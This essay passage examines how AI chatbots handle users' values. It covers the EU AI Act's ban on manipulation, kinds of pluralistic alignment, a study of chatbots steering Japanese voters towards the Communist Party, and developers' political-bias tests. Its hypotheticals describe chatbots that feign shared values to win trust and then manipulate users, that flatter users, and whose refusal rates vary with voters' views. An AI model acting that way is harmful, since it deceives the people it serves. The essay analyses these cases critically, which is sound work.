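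Nearly all of this evidence comes from single messages or short conversations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalisation and that most used simplified, one-off situations. Nobody has run the experiment needed to test the fourth chatbot, in which an AI reflects people's values for months before asking them for something. An extra 0.4 points per conversation might add up over a hundred conversations or stop growing after three. Trust might also have little effect until the chatbot makes a recommendation that the user can't check.

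### What the EU has banned

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, but only if they meet certain conditions. The technique must be intended to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

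Feigning shared values could count as a deceptive technique under the EU AI Act, especially if a company told its chatbot to pose as a parent or a fellow believer. The case is harder to make against a company whose chatbot learned to mirror its users during training, because the Act refers to "purposefully" deceptive techniques. Still, the technique only has to have the effect of distorting people's behavior, even if that wasn't the aim, and under the Act's preamble the company doesn't have to intend the harm.

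Harm and causation are the main obstacles to applying the ban. The preamble mentions serious effects on people's health or finances. A parent who turns down a promotion after a chatbot pretended to share their family values has lost some income, but may have wanted the evenings at home. The parent might also have refused the promotion anyway, so a court would face the same agreement confound as researchers. The ban is much more likely to apply to a chatbot that poses as a fellow Christian and talks someone out of cancer treatment or into handing over their savings.

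The first two chatbots would probably be legal unless they deceived the parent about something important. The fourth could break the law if it used the parent's trust to sell something ruinous, but selling an overpriced tutoring service might not be harmful enough. A shift of half a point in political attitudes would be even harder to bring under the ban, because it does no obvious harm to any one person, even if a popular chatbot causes it in millions of people. A chatbot that built up trust in order to lie but never told the lie, like the liar in Gorin's example, would have led nobody to a harmful decision.

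## Should an AI adapt to each user's values, disclose its own or show several views?

The EU's ban covers only manipulation that causes significant harm, so developers largely decide how a chatbot should treat its users' values. They have four main options, which the parent's question about the promotion can illustrate.

An adaptive chatbot would remember that the parent puts family first and recommend turning the job down. A neutral one would describe what the job offers and what the family would give up, without recommending anything. One that discloses its leaning might recommend family time and add that it tends to favour family over career. Another could present several positions, such as the best case for each choice.

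All four approaches have weaknesses. Adapting works badly if the chatbot has misjudged the parent's values. Neutral advice leaves the hardest part to the parent, who must still decide how much the evenings at home are worth. Disclosure helps only if the stated leaning is accurate and the parent knows how to allow for it. If the chatbot presents several positions, someone has to decide which ones to include.

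### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralism in AI means serving people with different values without imposing one set on everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a language model can do this, and later research mostly uses its terms.

Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Both answers to the parent's question would qualify. An AI doesn't need to give several answers when a question has a verifiable one.

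Steerable pluralism means a model can faithfully take on a chosen value, culture or school of thought. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism because it steers the model towards one user's values.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population would. It suits tasks like predicting a survey, but it makes for strange advice. Suppose that turning down the promotion is right for 70 out of 100 parents, given what each of them values. A distributional chatbot would recommend turning it down 70% of the time, no matter who was asking, and would give the right advice in

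0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of cases. A chatbot that told everyone to turn it down would be right 70% of the time, and one that knew each parent's values could do better still.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues gave models international opinion surveys before and after this training and compared the models' answers with people's. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American opinion rose from 0.36 to 0.52. By comparison, American and Japanese opinion were 0.26 apart. Those models are now old, but developers still train on ratings, which can make a view held by a third of people almost vanish from a model's answers.

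A model can't always be pluralistic in all three ways at once. If 5% of people hold a reasonable view, an Overton answer includes it every time, while a distributional model gives it to one user in twenty. Developers must also decide which answers are reasonable, which values a user may choose, or which population to match, depending on the kind of pluralism. If they make the Overton window too wide, a fringe claim gets the same space as a well-supported one. If they steer by broad labels such as nationality, the model may produce stereotypes.

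Later work has mostly tried to build what the proposal described. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which models representing different communities each contribute a view and another model merges them. It then presents a single small model trained to produce the range of views by itself. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, extended steerability to the strength of a value, so that a developer can specify how strongly a model expresses tradition, for example.

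A model can also look well steered when it isn't. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed an organization's own way of reaching decisions. In one domain, models made similarly accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed that process. In the same way, a chatbot with decision alignment but not reason alignment could suit the parent for months, until a case came up in which its reasons led to a different decision.

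### The case for a personal adviser, and against

A chatbot that gives everyone the same recommendation will serve some people's aims and cultures better than others'. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI suggestions made Indian people's writing more Western and less specific about their own culture. A chatbot that adapted to those writers would impose less on them.

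But the chatbot has to get the user's values right. In the earlier example, the promotion improved the parent's career by 6 points and worsened family life by 5. If family gets a share *w* of the weight, the job is worth

6 × (1 − *w*) − 5 × *w* = 6 − 11*w*

which is positive when *w* is below about 55%. The parent's true weight is 70%, so the job is a mistake. If the chatbot infers 50%, it will recommend the job anyway, and present the recommendation as tailored to the parent. An error of the same size would do no harm to a parent whose true weight was 90%.

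Errors of this kind are likely. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the model's estimates of some users' values were still poor after a month of chats. When Kim, Hyeon and colleagues gave a model value profiles to help it predict people's survey answers, its accuracy in the religion category rose from 44.5% to 57.4%, but more than four in ten predictions were still wrong.

A chatbot could avoid guessing the parent's priorities by advising them to take the job if career matters to them nearly as much as family, and to turn it down otherwise. The parent would still have to know their own priorities and trust the 6 and the 5, which are also judgements.

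Philosophers raise a different worry in the debate about "artificial moral advisors". *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the case for building such advisers, which is that people often fail to live up to their own principles because of bias, emotion or the complexity of a decision, and an AI could help them reason better from values they already have. Leuenberger (2025) objects that a personalised adviser extrapolates conservatively from a person's existing commitments and so leaves less room for moral development, and prefers a general adviser that shows everyone competing views. Landes and colleagues (2025) care more about the adviser's role, and distinguish an AI that acts as a moral authority from an "inspiration machine" that asks Socratic questions and develops the user's own reasoning.

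Leuenberger's objection is strongest at turning points in a person's life. Suppose the parent spent ten years talking to a chatbot about deadlines and pay rises before the children were born. A profile built from those chats would describe the parent's old priorities, and advice based on it would steer the parent back towards work. The objection is weaker for someone with settled values who wants help applying them without rearguing them every time.

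The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. An adviser that knows what a person cares about can more easily find an objection that person will take seriously, as Scott did in Nguyen's example. The danger comes from using that knowledge only to choose conclusions. Finding out whether personalised advisers would harm people's moral development in this way would take studies that follow users for years.

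A related fear is that people may lose touch with how others see things if each person's chatbot starts from that person's values. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is a reason not to assume this, because people who leaned opposite ways moved closer together after talking to an ordinary, fairly sycophantic chatbot. But the participants all used general-purpose models, and chatbots that keep a separate long-term profile of each user might not have the same effect.

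### How left-leaning voters got the Communist Party

Japan's general election of 8 February 2026 came at very short notice, and news media reported that voters were relying on chatbots to choose among eleven parties. In the last week of the campaign, Miyazaki and Hall tested what advice chatbots might give those voters (*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, 2026).

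Researchers sent 36,300 requests from invented voters to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Two of the five were the same version of Grok, one of which could also search posts on X. Each request gave the voter's sex and region, and whether they lived in a town or the country. Most also included one policy view, which the voter called the most important. In every request, the voter asked the model to name one party.

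The models adapted much more to voters' policy views than to their demographic details. A policy view could change the chance of a particular recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for demographic details. When voters opposed amending the constitution, the chance that a model recommended the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model.

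Personalisation may not fully explain these recommendations, because on every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same one, most often the Social Democrats. Two other parties agreed with strengthening ties with China, while the Communists had told a newspaper that they neither agreed nor disagreed. Yet GPT-5 Mini was 60 percentage points more likely to recommend the Communists to a voter who wanted closer cooperation with China, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 42 points more likely.

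Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to which sources the models could access. The Communist Party's open website, which hosts its newspaper *Akahata*, was among the sites the models cited most. *Akahata*'s pages look like those of any news outlet. Major Japanese newspapers, meanwhile, block AI companies' software from their sites.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Both versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet had some of the strongest leanings towards the Communists. GPT-5 Mini relied much more on party websites and had a weaker leaning on the constitution. A follow-up in March tested newer models with web search on and off. Left-leaning views raised Communist recommendations by 56 points in GPT-5.4 with web search and 60 without it, and by 43 and 42 points in Claude Opus 4.6. In two older models, the effect weakened considerably without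 web search. Some models may have learned the association in training, possibly from the same open pages, but no part of the study varied only the sources.

The test was also harsher than real use, since a voter who explains five or six views gives a chatbot more information than one who states a single view. The study didn't measure how anyone voted. Even so, the failure would be hard for a user to notice. If a voter opposes changing the constitution and hears only that the Communists oppose it too, the information is true and fits their values, but it leaves out the other parties that agree with them.

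An Overton answer would have supplied that list. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) also proposes that election commissions publish party positions in machine-readable form. It quotes Hall on a second problem that better sources wouldn't solve, which is how an AI should turn a voter's values into political guidance.

### What developers promise about politics

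One response is to refuse to recommend a party, but refusal rates can also vary with voters' views. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 21.1% of voters with right-leaning views and 16.4% of those with left-leaning views. The rate was 37.9% for voters who wanted fewer foreign workers.

The main developers say they aim for balance rather than silence. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, describe each side in terms that side would accept, and give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic has also trained Claude on the principle that it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives, whereas Leuenberger would presumably want an AI to do so.

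OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under its principle "Seek the truth together", OpenAI says its models should default to objectivity and avoid steering users with an agenda, though users and developers can customize much of the behaviour. Both companies also have commercial reasons to look neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration's rules for government purchases had made complaints of bias a serious business risk.

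Both companies have tested their models, though the published results cover models they have since replaced. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair written from opposite political sides. For instance, one request might ask for an essay in favour of a policy and the other for an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

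| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude graded itself, but this is less of a problem than it sounds because GPT-5 agreed with its grades on 92% of pairs. The models ran under different conditions, though. Claude, Grok and Llama had their developers' standing instructions, which can make a model more even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

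The score also measures something narrower than its name suggests. A sycophantic chatbot that argued passionately for whichever side the user was on could score 100%, because it would treat both sides alike. Anthropic's separate count of answers that acknowledged an opposing view is a better guide to what one user would see. Those results were much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1, 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok and 31% for Llama.

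OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that penalizes models for dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as their own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 graded answers to about 500 questions, with five versions of each topic that ranged from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than OpenAI's earlier ones. Emotionally charged questions increased bias, and liberal ones increased it most.

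OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. For example, if 1 response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses could be 2% of the political ones.

Independent tests have found more leaning than the companies' own tests. For example, Timoneda's audit found shifts towards the user's side, and Pradhan and colleagues recorded one-sided criticism, most often from Claude Sonnet 5. The independent tests covered newer models and used longer conversations or asked for help with thinking, whereas Anthropic's test used single requests, many of them for one-sided writing. OpenAI's test excluded web search, so it would not have caught a problem with sources like the one Miyazaki and Hall suspect in Japan.

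Anthropic's rules may also not apply everywhere. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.6 named a party for every Japanese voter who had stated a policy view and for none of the others. This does not necessarily break the rules, because the voters asked for a recommendation and the researchers used the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic lets those companies set different values. A voting app built on Claude may therefore handle requests for advice differently from Claude's own app.

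### Showing people what an AI values

If a chatbot can't be neutral, it could at least tell users which way it leans. Gao and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 149 people, 73 from India and 76 from the United States. Participants wrote two short texts, such as one about a favourite food or a request to their boss for two weeks off, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue each sentence.

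The researchers asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and plotted its answers in a bar chart to disclose as the AI's values. One group saw the chart before writing. A second group answered the 15 questions themselves and then saw the chart. A third group answered the questions and saw the AI's answers next to their own. The baseline group answered the questions but never saw the AI's values.

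The study measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the AI. Reliance averaged 20.1% lower in the three groups that saw the chart than in the baseline group. Only the group that saw the chart before answering any questions differed reliably from the baseline, with a share of 24% compared with 36%. Seeing the AI's values next to one's own had no detectable further effect. The researchers had expected this comparison to reduce reliance further, and they suggest it may have made the AI seem more like a person.

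The questions about participants' own values could explain part of even the reliable result, because the group behind it was the only one that started writing without answering them first. The groups that differed from the baseline only in seeing a chart showed no reliable effect. The researchers also seem to have counted each person's two texts as separate observations, which makes a difference look more certain than it is.

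Among people who saw the chart, those whose values were further from the AI's relied on it less, mainly because of differences on social questions such as the importance of family, friends and work. This is some evidence that measured value similarity matters for behaviour, not just stated preferences. But the analysis was exploratory and did not account for nationality. Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI and Americans 18%, so any difference between the two groups in distance from GPT-4o's values could have distorted the result.

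Lower reliance also doesn't necessarily show better judgement. People can't be wrong about their favourite food, so there was no bad advice to reject. Most of GPT-4o's suggestions had no bearing on the values in the chart, so people who saw the chart often rejected text for reasons unrelated to its content. Their writing was more individual, which is a gain in a personal story. On a contested question, the same reaction could lead someone to ignore a good argument. This may have happened when people who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party resisted what it told them about economics.

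As with the warnings about ChatGPT, a fair test of disclosure would need bad arguments as well as good ones. The disclosure would also have to be accurate. GPT-4o's survey answers may be a poor guide to how it would advise the parent, and Gao and colleagues did not claim that their chart captured the model's real values.

### Several voices and a built-in opponent

Showing several views avoids having to determine the user's values or the AI's. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose letting a user ask a question once and see answers side by side from several personas, each with its own outlook. They argue that a single polished answer discourages people from thinking, narrows their beliefs and flattens cultural differences, and that showing several voices could help with all three.

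Their paper reviews existing research and does not test the idea on users. They say researchers have mostly evaluated pluralistic AI with automated scores or expert ratings, and they give this gap as one reason for writing the paper.

The personas would usually run on the same model, so agreement among four of them would be much weaker evidence than agreement among four people. Using separate models may not help much, since models from three companies all recommended the same party to left-leaning Japanese voters. Personas also tend to drift in long conversations. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study that found significant drift within about eight turns.

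Users may also choose the voice they already agree with. In the blap experiment, people preferred to consult sources that shared their politics even when they had seen others do better. A parent who already wants the promotion could read only the ambitious persona's answer and feel well advised.

CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford, makes opposing views harder to skip by giving the user a single opponent. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed it for what they call radical moral disagreements, such as those about abortion, immigration and war, where people's identities are at stake and a compromise may not exist. They follow John Stuart Mill, who argued that people who never face a serious challenge hold even their true beliefs as "dead dogma". CONSIDER aims to help users understand their own values better, whether or not they change their minds.

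A user picks a topic and tells one AI agent what they believe, why, and how strongly. The agent writes a summary, which the user can correct. A second agent uses the summary to write an opposing profile with core values and commitments, and a third argues with the user from that profile. Other models then list where the two sides agreed and differed, and assess how far the user admitted uncertainty and took objections seriously.

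Fixing the opponent's position in advance is meant to prevent sycophancy. If a single chatbot improvised the opposing view, it might soften that view with each reply until it nearly agreed with the user. The design still depends on how one model defines the opposite of a belief. The parent's opponent could put career first, but could also think that the children would be better off with more money, or that the decision belongs equally to the other parent.

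So far, sixteen experts have tried the prototype, at a seminar in February 2026. The risks raised there include that users might come to prefer arguing with the AI to arguing with people, adopt its summary of their beliefs as their own, or treat the exchange as a contest to win. Being challenged might also harden their views. The prototype can't look anything up, so it may repeat stock arguments or leave a false claim uncorrected. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether it helps ordinary users understand their own values or makes them more willing to discuss abortion with a neighbour who disagrees.
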